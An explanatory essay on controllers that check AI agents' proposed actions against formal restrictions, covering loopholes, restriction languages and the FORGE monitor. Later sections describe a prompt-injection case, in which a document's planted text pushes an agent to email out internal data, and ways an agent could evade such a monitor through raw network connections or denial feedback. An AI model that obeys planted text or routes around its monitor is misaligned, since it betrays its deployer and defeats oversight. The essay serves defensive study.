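# Checking an AI's suggestion against its deployer's intent, written as formal restrictions

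## The parties, the suggestion and the gap between two sets

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send an email, pay an invoice, change a file or book a flight. Organisations that use agents often place a check between the output and its execution, meant to let through only what the organisation would want done. A program has no direct access to those wishes, which are largely in people's heads, but it can compare the output with rules written beforehand in a formal language, which has a fixed vocabulary and a fixed meaning for each expression. How far this comparison can stand in for the organisation's wishes is a question for computer security, legal theory and research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

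The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts an AI system to work. The system is the *proposer*, and a *suggestion* is any action, plan, program or answer it offers for execution. A *controller* is a person or program that accepts or rejects each suggestion before it takes effect. The deployer's *intent* is what the deployer wants and does not want, whether written down or not. A *restriction* is one formal statement that a suggestion must satisfy, and the *corpus* is all the restrictions in force plus the rules for combining them.

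*Sapien* (2026) describes a working controller. Before the agent begins a task, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that one task. An enforcer then checks each tool call the agent proposes and executes it only if the policy allows it. Refusals go back to the agent, which can try something else without involving the user. The policy is the weak point of any such arrangement, because recent enforcement systems, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes, give strong guarantees while the agent runs only if the policy supplied to them is correct.

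### Why the controller tests a text

Coding agents have long used the obvious alternative, which is to ask the deployer about each suggestion, with poor results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In an experiment, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and changed the text of one prompt to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

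Anthropic was announcing an automated replacement for these prompts, so it had an interest in the result, and testers with no project of their own at stake may have clicked faster than an owner would. But the company's users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People apparently do check plans against their intent when the questions are rare and worth reading, but a stream of small questions wears them out.

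A second AI model could instead guess the deployer's intent afresh for each suggestion. Anthropic's replacement is roughly this, a classifier that blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, so it is a serious alternative to the written corpus. Arguments for explicit rules favour the corpus. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains why OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants from its models, the company points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, whereas people can inspect and dispute an explicit rule. Askell and Carlsmith add in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, that clear rules make violations easier to spot and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them.

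Rules cannot cover every situation, and following them rigidly when they don't fit can lead to poor outcomes. Anthropic therefore prefers judgment for most of its models' conduct. It thinks firm rules make the most sense when errors would be severe, when judgment may not be robust, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. A check on an AI system whose judgment nobody can yet verify fits that description fairly well.

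The legal theorist Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, distinguishes two ways to handle a rule that fails to serve its purpose in a particular case. A particularistic decision-maker treats the rule as a rule of thumb and decides by the justification behind it. A rule-based decision-maker treats the rule as a reason in itself, even where it gives the wrong result by that justification. Schauer defends rules largely as devices for allocating power, and this defense also applies to the controller. If the controller waives a restriction whenever doing so seems to serve its purpose better, it takes the decision away from the deployer who wrote the restriction. It also has to guess the deployer's intent again, which the corpus was supposed to make unnecessary.

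### Permitted and acceptable

Suppose a charity uses an AI system to propose travel bookings for its staff. The corpus contains three restrictions: the fare must be at most $600, the departure must be no earlier than 06:00, and the carrier must be on a list of insured airlines. The charity also wants its staff to arrive fit to work, which none of the restrictions covers.

The *permitted set* contains the suggestions that the corpus allows, and the *acceptable set* contains those that fit the deployer's intent. Suppose the proposer can choose among 1,000 itineraries, of which 230 are permitted, 200 are acceptable and 190 are both. A *loophole* is a suggestion that is permitted but not acceptable, and there are 230 − 190 = 40 of them. *Over-restriction* is the rejection of an acceptable suggestion, which affects 200 − 190 = 10 itineraries. The other 760 are neither permitted nor acceptable.

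| | Acceptable to the charity | Not acceptable to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted by the corpus | Rightly accepted: 190 | Loophole: 40 |
| Not permitted by the corpus | Over-restriction: 10 | Rightly rejected: 760 |

One of the 40 loopholes is a $420 trip with a fourteen-hour overnight layover. It satisfies all three restrictions, but the traveller would arrive too tired to work. One of the 10 over-restrictions is a direct flight at $610. The traveller would arrive rested and the charity would happily pay the extra ten dollars, but the controller rejects the booking because it exceeds the $600 limit.

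The corpus and the intent agree on 950 of the 1,000 itineraries, but that total means little, because a controller that rejected everything would still agree with the charity on 800. It is more useful to know that 40 of the 230 permitted itineraries (17%) are loopholes and that the controller rejects 10 of the 200 acceptable ones (5%). The 17% is the chance of getting a loophole only if the proposer picks at random from the permitted set. A proposer that searches for the lowest fare may pick a loophole far more often, since the bad layovers tend to be on the cheap itineraries.

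The charity may not notice either error. If the controller returns its refusals to the proposer, as in *Sapien*, the proposer offers something else, and nobody at the charity learns that a better flight was available for $610. A booking that exploits a loophole is approved like any other.

Schauer traces this double misfit to the generality of rules. A minimum driving age of sixteen stands in for the aim that only responsible people should drive, but it is both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. The charity's fare limit likewise stands in for the aim of spending its money sensibly. Schauer also asks whether it matters which misfit an official corrects. An official who lets a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to claim less authority than one who stretches the sign to cover bears and pigs. He adds that this impression depends on a view about which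 official mistakes are worse. With an AI proposer the ranking is plausibly reversed, because refusing the overnight layover on an unwritten ground means a rebooking, while waiving the fare limit lets money leave the account.

The closest formal counterpart in work on AI agents comes from Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*. They define a policy as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns "permit" or "deny". An agent works under two such functions. The specified policy, π_spec, is the one that the written rules induce, and the required policy, π_req, gives the verdicts that the organisation actually needs. The policy gap is the set of all state–action pairs on which the two disagree:

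Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

where σ is the state and a the action. Pairs that π_spec permits and π_req denies correspond to loopholes, and pairs the other way round to over-restrictions. Including the state in the definition is a real improvement on a bare list of suggestions. The overnight layover may be perfectly acceptable if the traveller has a free day before the meeting, so the same itinerary can move in or out of the acceptable set while the corpus stays as it was.

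Most of the examples Choi and colleagues give are refusals. An airline's written policy offers compensation when a flight is delayed and the customer wants to change or cancel the booking. Read literally, this excludes a customer who only reports the delay, although the airline meant to compensate anyone affected. A shop allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product, so a customer whose chair arrives broken cannot get an identical one. An agent that follows such a policy faithfully gets the case wrong. Choi and colleagues call this an alignment failure, to distinguish it from an execution failure, in which the agent fails to follow the written rules. They built the cases from a benchmark of simulated customer service. Where its answer labels contradicted the policy documents, they treated the labels as the true requirement. The cases illustrate how written rules go wrong,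 but do not provide an estimate of how often this happens in real companies.

*Loophole* and *intent* have other uses that can mislead here. *Loophole* often implies a motive. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), a model told to keep as many gold rings as possible is asked for "some" of them and exploits the loophole by taking the word to mean one. The charity's forty loopholes require no motive, because a booking counts as a loophole based on where it falls in the table, whatever produced it. *Intent* also has a narrower sense. *ActPlane* (2026) uses "policy intent" for the semantic meaning of a written policy, and studies the difference between that meaning and what the software enforces in 64 software projects. Even if software enforced the charity's policy exactly as meant, all forty loopholes could remain, since the wish for rested staff was never in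 the policy.

### Whose intent counts

So far the charity has had one mind. In practice its finance committee sets the fare limit, its travel desk knows how staff actually travel, a contractor configured the booking system, and the member of staff who needs the ticket has wishes too. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, propose an order for such cases. They recognise three trusted sources: organisational intent O (company policy, legal duties, security rules), role intent R (the responsibilities and limits of the job that the agent does) and developer intent D (the purpose built into its instructions, tools and workflows). Conflicts follow the precedence

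O ≻ R ≻ D.

A lower source may refine what a higher source leaves open, but it cannot authorise what a higher source prohibits. The user's intent is not part of this order. A request may be legitimate, mistaken, out of scope or malicious, so the controller checks it against the trusted sources and does not treat it as one of them.

In the charity's case, this order lets the travel desk rule out overnight layovers if the finance committee is silent on them, which would make the $420 trip unacceptable. If only the traveller wants to arrive rested, that wish counts as user intent, and the trip may not be a loophole under this scheme. Neither the travel desk nor the contractor can approve the $610 flight if the committee means its limit strictly. The flight counts as an over-restriction only because the committee itself would have accepted it.

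Other accounts give the user more standing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) puts the human user in the bottom layer of its model as the source of legitimate authority. Every later action should be traceable to what the user delegated, and the user should be able to contest it afterwards. The deployer occupies the next layer and may prohibit what a user requests. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build on its models, then users, but they call this "not a strict hierarchy", since users have some entitlements that a business cannot override. OpenAI's chain of command runs from the company through developers to users. OpenAI asks its models to respect both the letter and the spirit of the higher instruction, though a formal check cannot test the spirit directly.

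Security engineering cannot choose among these orders because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says, deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a normative choice about governance. The order of Copty and colleagues suits an agent that strangers can talk to, where treating requests as trusted would let any stranger control the agent. It suits a personal assistant much less well, because the user and the deployer are usually the same person. Somebody has to settle the order before anyone can define the acceptable set, and two charities with identical corpora but different orders will count different numbers of loopholes.

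### Fixing the intent before the outcome

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly and that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. This makes intent easy to reconstruct after the event. Unless the deployer fixes it independently of the outcome, almost any harmful result can be called "unintended", and the claim that a system departed from its deployer's intent cannot be tested.

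Großmann draws a parallel with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that year, the system did what people wanted. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on eventual consequences would classify the system as misaligned in retrospect, and it is unclear how many years one would have to wait before judging it.

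The charity has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the controller accepts a direct flight at $580 and a strike then strands the traveller for two days. The controller was right to accept the booking, and calling it a loophole afterwards would lead someone to repair a corpus that had worked. It would also be a mistake to call the itinerary with the fourteen-hour layover acceptable because the traveller happened to sleep through it.

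If intent includes wishes that nobody has put into words, a charity can hardly fix all of it in advance, but it can judge examples in advance. If the travel desk sees the $420 itinerary before anyone flies, it will reject it at once, even if layovers had never come up. So the cut-off for evidence of intent should be the outcome rather than the suggestion. Looking at a proposal gives the deployer fair evidence of its own wishes, but any conclusions it draws after hearing how the trip went are suspect.

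Copty and colleagues apply this discipline to the test set for their method. A fixed procedure assigns each sample a label, from benign to malicious, before a language model writes the text of the interaction. If a later check finds that the text does not match the label, they discard the sample rather than change the label. They kept 887 of 1,000 candidates, and a manual review of 100 of these found 98% correctly labelled. The organisations and their policies are synthetic, however, and the procedure stipulates their intent. With a real deployer, a person would have to judge the itineraries.

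Großmann would not expect this to settle much in general. People's intentions conflict and change, and AI systems may change them, so a target fixed today may be the wrong one next year. But he accepts that a deployer can specify the target explicitly for narrow tasks, for instance by limiting an agent to approved actions, and booking flights for a charity is a very narrow task. The charity can also date its judgments. If fares rise and the finance committee decides $700 is reasonable, the acceptable set changes from that day on, but this doesn't affect whether last month's rejections were correct.

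## Languages for writing restrictions

The charity's three restrictions are still in English, so before a program can check them, somebody has to decide what counts as a fare, which clock 06:00 refers to and where to find the list of insured airlines. Writing them in a restriction language requires those decisions. The language's vocabulary consists of *predicates*, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of given things, and functions, such as "fare", that return a value. Connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if") join these into restrictions, and a verdict rule determines from the results whether to accept or reject the suggestion.

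For a suggested itinerary s, the charity's corpus becomes

Permitted(s) ⇔ fare(s) ≤ 600 ∧ departure(s) ≥ 06:00 ∧ Insured(carrier(s))

where ∧ means "and". The sign ⇔ ("exactly when") supplies the verdict rule: the controller accepts an itinerary that meets all three conditions and rejects any other.

A deployed language looks only slightly different. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe an open-source language that Amazon Web Services uses to decide who may do what in its products. A Cedar policy starts with an effect, either "permit" or "forbid". A scope then limits who is acting (the principal), the action and the thing acted on (the resource), and optional conditions follow. The charity could write:

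```
permit (principal, action == Action::"book", resource)
when { resource.fare <= 600 &&
       360 <= resource.departs &&
       resource.carrier in Carriers::"insured" };
```

Here 360 is 06:00 in minutes after midnight.

Both versions give each itinerary one carrier, but a trip with a connection may have two, a flaw that was easy to miss in English. If the booking system records only the airline that sold the ticket, an uninsured airline can fly the second leg without violating the restriction. The charity needs to require that every leg's carrier is insured, and some restriction languages cannot express "every".

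### Four families

The simplest languages compare one field with one fixed value, as in fare(s) ≤ 600. A finance committee can read such a limit and dispute it without help. But these languages can't range over the legs of a trip. They also can't compare two people, so they can't express a rule against travellers approving their own bookings.

Rules over relations can do both. *Datalog*, originally a database language, builds them from statements of the form "head :- conditions", where the head follows if all the conditions hold. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it to control AI agents. The charity's rule about legs becomes

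```
Deny(s) :- Leg(s, l), Carrier(l, c), not Insured(c).
```

One uninsured leg is enough to trigger it. Datalog rules can also refer to themselves. Suppose that somebody above the traveller in the organisation must sign for each trip:

```
Above(x, y) :- Manages(x, y).
Above(x, z) :- Manages(x, y), Above(y, z).
Approved(s) :- Traveller(s, t), Signed(m, s), Above(m, t).
Deny(s) :- Booking(s), not Approved(s).
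```

The second line allows the chain of managers to be any length. Palumbo and colleagues use the same technique to track information. Suppose an agent reads a document from a stranger, then a confidential file, then tries to email someone outside the organisation. Their rule blocks the email call, even though it may look harmless by itself, because it depends, through any number of intermediate steps, on both an untrusted source and a confidential one.

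Cedar's support for relations is more limited. A policy can compare the attributes of two entities, such as to check whether the person asking owns the document, and can test membership of a group through any number of parent groups. Cedar has no general loops, so the charity would have to load its reporting chain as groups before a policy could use the chain. These limits let Cutler and colleagues translate Cedar policies into formulas that a solver can always decide, so they can check whether two versions of a corpus ever give different verdicts. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such analyses are not always complete for fully recursive Datalog.

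A Datalog corpus with a log of past events can check that approval came before purchase. *Temporal logic* adds direct ways to describe what must happen later. Its operator G means "always" and F means "eventually", and some versions attach time limits. One formula that Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, take from earlier work contains the condition G[470,491](z < 1.69), which requires the quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The charity could require a receipt within thirty days of every return:

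G(returned → F[0,30] receipt)

This formula mixes two kinds of requirement that a controller should keep apart. *Safety* means that something bad never happens, and *liveness* means that something good eventually does. In the capture-the-flag game that Siu and colleagues use, a team must avoid its opponents (safety) and bring the flag home (liveness). A controller can enforce safety by vetoing suggestions, but it can never detect a breach of a plain "eventually", because the receipt might still arrive later. The thirty-day limit makes the breach detectable on day 31, but vetoing suggestions still doesn't produce a receipt.

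*Deontic logic* is the logic of duties and permissions. Hilpinen and McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, date its full modern form to von Wright's work in the early 1950s. Deontic logic adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", and uses it to define permission, so p is permissible when ¬p (not p) is not a duty. O(p) can be true while p is false, so the language can describe a duty and its breach together.

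*Defeasible logic* handles exceptions by letting a stronger rule defeat a weaker one. The charity could keep "no departures before 06:00" and add a higher-ranked rule that medical evacuations may leave at any hour. In a language without ranking, the exception has to go inside the restriction, as departure(s) ≥ 06:00 ∨ Medical(s), where ∨ means "or", and somebody has to edit the restriction for every new exception. Ranking avoids these edits, but to know what a rule does, a reader must also read every rule that might defeat it.

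### Duties that apply after a breach

Deployers often want a second-best outcome when something has already gone wrong. Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paper "Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic" showed that this is hard to formalise. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. The final premise is that he doesn't go.

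The charity can easily end up with the same structure. Let w stand for "the fare is within the limit" and a for "the agent alerts the finance committee":

1. The fare ought to be within the limit: O(w).
2. It ought to be that if the fare is within the limit, the agent sends no alert: O(w → ¬a).
3. If the fare is over the limit, the agent ought to send an alert: ¬w → O(a).
4. The fare is over the limit: ¬w.

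Lines 1 and 2 together give O(¬a), a duty to send no alert. Lines 3 and 4 give O(a), a duty to send one. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so the four lines contradict each other under it, although they describe a sensible office policy.

Rewriting line 2 as w → O(¬a) removes the clash, but the rewritten line then follows from line 4 alone, because in classical logic a conditional with a false first half is true. It would hold even if the charity had no policy on alerts for cheap fares. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, many formalisations are either inconsistent or break some other plausible condition, such as the independence of the four sentences.

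*On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) gives the usual diagnosis. What we ought to do depends on the best world we can still reach, which may not be a perfect one. Nobody alerts the committee in a world where every fare is within the limit, but after someone has bought a $700 ticket, the best remaining option includes an alert. Many logicians therefore use a two-place operator, O(B/A), for "B ought to be the case given A". Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, find two quite different operators of this kind in the literature and think each captures only part of the idea.

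A controller can mostly avoid the problem. If it blocks every purchase over the limit, line 3 matters only when something else causes the breach, such as an airline repricing a ticket after the sale. The charity can then forbid the agent from closing a trip's file if the fare exceeded $600 and nobody has alerted the committee. This rule is a condition on facts and contains no O, so no conflict arises. But it doesn't record that the expensive fare was a breach. If a later editor drops the ban on expensive purchases because the alert rule seems to cover them, the proposer may buy a ticket at any price as long as it sends the alert.

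### Silence, conflict and missing facts

Every corpus will meet suggestions that its authors never considered. Suppose the charity has two rules. One permits a flight if it meets the three travel conditions, and the other forbids any booking to a country under an official travel warning. If a denial overrides a permission, the verdicts are:

| Suggestion | Matching rules | Permit by default | Deny by default |
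|---|---|---|---|
| $420 flight meeting all three conditions, no warning | Permit | Accept | Accept |
| The same flight to a country under a warning | Permit and forbid | Reject | Reject |
| $610 direct flight, no warning | None | Accept | Reject |
| $90 hire car, no warning | None | Accept | Reject |

The same two rules give opposite verdicts on the last two suggestions. Under "permit by default", the permit rule has no effect. A $5,000 first-class seat would pass, because the fare limit only says when a flight has permission, and nothing needs permission. The opposite mistake is to write only prohibitions under "deny by default", which rejects everything.

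Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, found that "allow" rules had no effect in his prototype for deciding which plans an AI agent may carry out, because it admitted whatever its policies didn't prohibit. When he tried Cedar policies on it, he realised that it would have admitted every request their "forbid" rules didn't catch.

Cedar's documentation argues for denying by default because readers then need to understand only what each policy contains, not what it leaves out. Palumbo and colleagues leave the default to each deployment. For an AI proposer, the tradeoff is mainly that permitting by default risks loopholes in unforeseen cases, while denying by default risks over-restriction. Denying is better when an action is hard to undo, provided someone reviews the refusals.

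In Cedar and in Palumbo and colleagues' work, a denial overrides a permission. Cedar's designers argue that a reader can then understand each "forbid" policy without knowing which permissions exist now or will exist later. However, no permission can make an exception to a prohibition, so the prohibition itself needs an "unless" clause to allow, for example, a medical evacuation from a country under a warning. Letting the outcome depend on the order of evaluation, which Cedar avoids, is worse. Chernov imagines a company with one policy that prefers stored results when a new request closely resembles an old one, and another that requires fresh computation for regulatory summaries. If the software applies them in sequence, the result may depend on which comes first.

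Missing facts can cause subtler errors. Datalog makes the *closed-world assumption*, which treats any fact the program cannot derive as false. Whether this is safe depends on how the restriction is worded. If an airline's record is missing, a rule that denies flights on carriers that are *not insured* will reject the booking because "insured" counts as false, but a rule that denies flights on *grounded* carriers will allow it because "grounded" also counts as false. Restrictions that guard against serious harm should therefore require proof of the safe condition.

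Cedar treats a missing attribute as an error and skips any policy that produces one. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post on pitfalls in the language, gives an example with two policies. The first permits connections to every endpoint. The second forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field marks the call as coming from the administrators' network. When a call comes from anywhere else, the application omits the field instead of setting it to false. The second policy then produces an error, so Cedar skips it and allows a connection that the policy was meant to block.

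Cedar's designers considered denying every request that produced an error, but decided against it because an application with 100 working policies might start refusing everything when someone added a faulty 101st. That concern is reasonable for a shop serving customers, but an interruption is often acceptable for an AI agent. Because Cedar reports errors along with its decision, the agent's controller can deny any request that produces one. A schema, which declares the fields that each kind of request contains, also lets Cedar's validator catch the missing field while someone is still writing the policy.

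### Gaps and contradictions

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin worked out a systematic way to search for undecided cases. They list the properties that matter to a legal question and treat each combination of present and absent properties as a case, so n properties give 2ⁿ cases. They then check which solution the rules attach to each case. A *normative gap* is a case with no solution, and a contradiction is a case with incompatible solutions. Their main example, from Argentine law, is the recovery of real estate from a holder who acquired it from someone other than the owner. Three properties matter (whether the person who transferred it acted in good faith, whether the holder did, and whether the holder paid), so there are eight cases.

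The charity can do the same with two rules, "trips over $600 are forbidden" and "urgent trips are permitted":

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| $600 or less | Permitted | No solution: gap |
| Over $600 | Permitted and forbidden: contradiction | Forbidden |

The gap covers the most ordinary trips the charity makes, which nobody thought to mention.

*Mind the (legal) gap* (Barca, 2020) recounts how Alchourrón and Bulygin showed that the principle "whatever the rules do not forbid, they permit" cannot prove legal systems complete. They distinguish two senses of "permitted". If it only means that no rule forbids the act, the principle is trivially true and does not close the gap in the rules. If it means that some rule grants permission, the principle is false for any act the rules don't cover, unless the system contains a rule permitting everything it doesn't forbid. Barca also discusses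 Ruiz Manero and Bayón, who reply that the principle, suitably reinterpreted, expresses a true and widely held belief.

A default always produces a verdict, but if no rule covers an ordinary cheap trip, the verdict comes from a software setting and may have nothing to do with what the charity wants. Cedar lists the "forbid" policies responsible for each denial, and the list is empty if the request failed only because no policy permitted it. A deployer can collect the denials with empty lists as a record of the gaps that the proposer has run into. Under "permit by default", the equivalent record would be the acceptances that no rule supports.

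Alchourrón and Bulygin also separate two problems that are easy to confuse with a normative gap. A *gap of knowledge* arises when nobody knows the relevant facts, such as whether an airline is insured. A *gap of recognition* arises when the facts are known but the concept is vague, such as whether a ticket for a short flight followed by a six-hour bus ride counts as a "flight". The closed-world assumption gives an answer when there is a gap of knowledge, though the answer may be wrong. When there is a gap of recognition, someone has to define the predicate more precisely.

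Having denials override permissions resolves the charity's contradiction by forbidding the urgent $700 trip. It does not help when prohibitions together leave nothing permitted. In another of Chernov's examples, a financial company requires personal data from the EU to stay in two European regions, and requires sensitive financial data to go through a highly trusted service. The only such service runs in the United States. Each rule is sensible, but no plan can satisfy both for a dataset that contains both kinds of data. Unless the company analyzes the rules together beforehand, it discovers the conflict when a request fails.

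### How much real policy fits

Chernov used his prototype to measure how much existing policy a small restriction language can express. He took 49 policies from the Gatekeeper library. These policies vet changes to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Gatekeeper acts as a controller, admitting or rejecting each proposed configuration before it takes effect. The library includes 180 sample configurations labelled with the correct verdicts. Chernov rewrote the policies in his own grammar but left the samples and verdicts unchanged, so a bad encoding would show up as a disagreement with the labelled verdicts.

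Chernov's original grammar belonged to the simplest family. It compared one field with one value and could express 3 of the 49 policies. Of the 49, 45 range over a collection, typically to require that every software container in a configuration comes from an approved source. The charity has the same problem with connecting flights. After Chernov added "all" and "any", membership in lists and a negated match, the grammar covered 28 policies. The other 21 need counting, sums or other arithmetic over quantities, or general pattern matching on text. The grammar also couldn't express a limit of four trips per person per year, because that would require counting.

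The encoded policies at first agreed with the library on 37 of 42 cases, and all five failures involved exemptions. The library rejects a privileged container unless that same container is on an exempt list, but Chernov's grammar could only attach the exception to the configuration as a whole. After he fixed this, agreement rose to 42 of 42, with 19 admissions and 23 denials. An encoding that admitted everything would have scored only 45%. But Chernov had repaired the grammar using the same cases, and he left out nine others that needed features it still lacked. The perfect score shows that the grammar can reproduce these verdicts, but it is weak evidence of how the grammar would do on new cases.

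The published Cedar examples were much harder. They come without expected verdicts, so Chernov generated every combination of principal, action and resource in an example's data and used the output of Cedar's own software as the standard. Only 8 of 35 policy conditions (23%) fitted his extended grammar. The main obstacle was that 24 of the 35 compared one entity's attributes with another's, and his rules could compare a field only with a constant.

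The prototype matched Cedar's decisions on 78 of 81 requests in the part of a video-streaming example that could be encoded. Cedar denies 71 of these requests, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 88%. The prototype allowed seven of the ten requests that Cedar allows and denied the other three because they depended on permissions with time conditions, which its grammar could not express. Under "deny by default", a missing permission makes the system too restrictive, but a missing prohibition can create a loophole, so a deployer using a language of limited expressiveness should first check which prohibitions the language cannot express.

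These percentages describe Chernov's small grammar. The original languages of the Gatekeeper and Cedar policies can express all of them. Both collections also contain only rules that somebody had already formalised, so neither would include the charity's wish that its staff arrive fit to work. A restriction language can probably express a much smaller share of an organisation's wishes than of its formal policies.

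## How the controller reaches a verdict

A program applies a corpus of restrictions by holding back each suggestion, collecting the facts that the restrictions mention, and evaluating the restrictions on those facts. It then returns a verdict, preferably with reasons. Security engineers call such a program a *reference monitor*. FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues built to enforce their Datalog rules on AI agents, is a detailed example.

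FORGE wraps the functions an agent uses to call tools and common libraries for sending web requests. The agent plans and retries as before, but each wrapped call pauses until the monitor responds. The wrappers also record what the agent reads and produces in an *event graph*. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. A language model's reply gets an arrow from every message in its context, since an outside observer can't tell which of them the model used.

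### One email, step by step

Palumbo and colleagues describe the blocked email from the previous section event by event. After an opening system message (v0), the user asks for a summary of an outside vendor's document (v1). The agent calls the file tool (v2) and receives the document (v3), which contains text meant to make the agent leak internal data. The agent then asks for an internal file (v4), receives its sensitive contents (v5), and tries to email someone outside the organisation (v6).

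FORGE suspends the email call and identifies the message that led to it. It then waits until the rule engine has received every event that v6 may depend on, because a decision made a moment too early could miss the fact that v5 was sensitive. The engine's database combines facts about the action, the verified identity of whoever is acting, and the event graph. Five of these facts matter here:

```
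ExternalSend(v6).    UntrustedInput(v3).    SensitiveInput(v5).
DependsOn(v6, v3).   DependsOn(v6, v5).
```

The corpus has five rules, numbered here for reference:

```
R1   Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
R2   Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
R3   HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
R4   HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
R5   Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
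```

The engine applies the rules to the facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears:

| Rule | Facts it uses | Fact it adds |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | UntrustedInput(v3) | Tainted(v3) |
| R2 | DependsOn(v6, v3), Tainted(v3) | Tainted(v6) |
| R3 | SensitiveInput(v5) | HasSecret(v5) |
| R4 | DependsOn(v6, v5), HasSecret(v5) | HasSecret(v6) |
| R5 | ExternalSend(v6), Tainted(v6), HasSecret(v6) | Deny(v6) |

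Since the database now contains Deny(v6), FORGE never releases the email. If the agent had first copied the vendor's text into a note and then written the email from the note, R2 would have applied twice, once from document to note and once from note to email. R5 would not have applied to an email to a colleague, or to one that depended only on public documents.

None of these rules depends on what the email says. A reply of "thanks, received" would get the same verdict, because the model had both documents in its context when it wrote the reply. If the charity's agent read a hotel's web page, opened a traveller's passport file and emailed the hotel the passport number it needs for the reservation, R5 would block the email, which would be an over-restriction.

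A denial comes with a trace of the facts and rules behind it, which the agent can often use to recover. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' experiments, agents assessing drug side effects queried a US government database 40 times without the required approval, over 15 trials. With FORGE running, the monitor blocked such requests and showed the agents which approval they lacked. All 15 trials still ended with the right answer. A less cooperative proposer could use the same feedback to learn exactly which conditions it has to meet.

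### The guarantee and its assumptions

FORGE guarantees that if the corpus yields a denial for an action, the action doesn't execute. This holds however confused or hostile the agent is, because the guarantee doesn't rely on assumptions about the model's reasoning. An instruction in the agent's prompt provides no such guarantee. In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, an instruction not to leak data failed in all five trials, while FORGE prevented the leak in every trial. The guarantee follows almost directly from how the monitor works, so its practical value depends on whether its assumptions are true.

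The monitor must intercept every relevant action. An agent that opens a raw network connection bypasses the wrapped libraries, and FORGE's guarantees don't cover what the agent does there. Keeping credentials away from the agent helps. For web requests, FORGE can add the credential itself after approving the call, so an agent that found another route would have no credential to log in with.

The facts must also be true. R5 blocks the email only if somebody has marked the vendor's document as untrusted and the internal file as sensitive. In one experiment, the rules look up a file's classification by its path, so a secret memo saved in the wrong folder would count as harmless. The arrows in the event graph must also be correct. Palumbo and colleagues describe extra arrows as conservative, since they can only lead to more blocking. That is true of a rule like R5, but some of their other rules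 allow an action when it depends on an earlier approval, and there an extra arrow could connect an action to an approval given for something else.

Finally, the policy must match its authors' intent, since FORGE allows any unsafe action the policy permits. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that let the agent change the policy or the monitor.

### Security and completed work

Palumbo and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of enforcement on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. In the attacked runs, text planted in the material the agent reads is meant to divert it from the user's task. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They ran each configuration five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In the four configurations below, the software also repeats the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

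| Defence added | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks not fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| List of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, context policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, argument policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the harmful calls. The last column leaves out attempts that FORGE blocked completely.

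The context policy comes from an earlier system, FIDES. It blocks every consequential action once the agent has read anything untrusted, so the agent finishes only a third of its tasks. The argument policy traces where individual values come from. The recipient of a message, for example, must come from the user's request or another trusted source. The user must also have asked for the kind of effect the action has, such as a deletion. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the engine uses the file listing to work out which file that is and compares it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, a new listing would show the next file as the largest, so another rule blocks the action if any listing in the context points to a different file.

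The argument policy nearly doubles the number of completed tasks with equally good security, but the completion rate is still about 21 percentage points lower than with no added defence. The list of allowed tools, which a language model draws up from the user's request, lowers the rate by only 10 points, though it lets through 3.1% of the attacks and provides no guarantee. The list may be the better choice for a deployer whose agent can do little damage.

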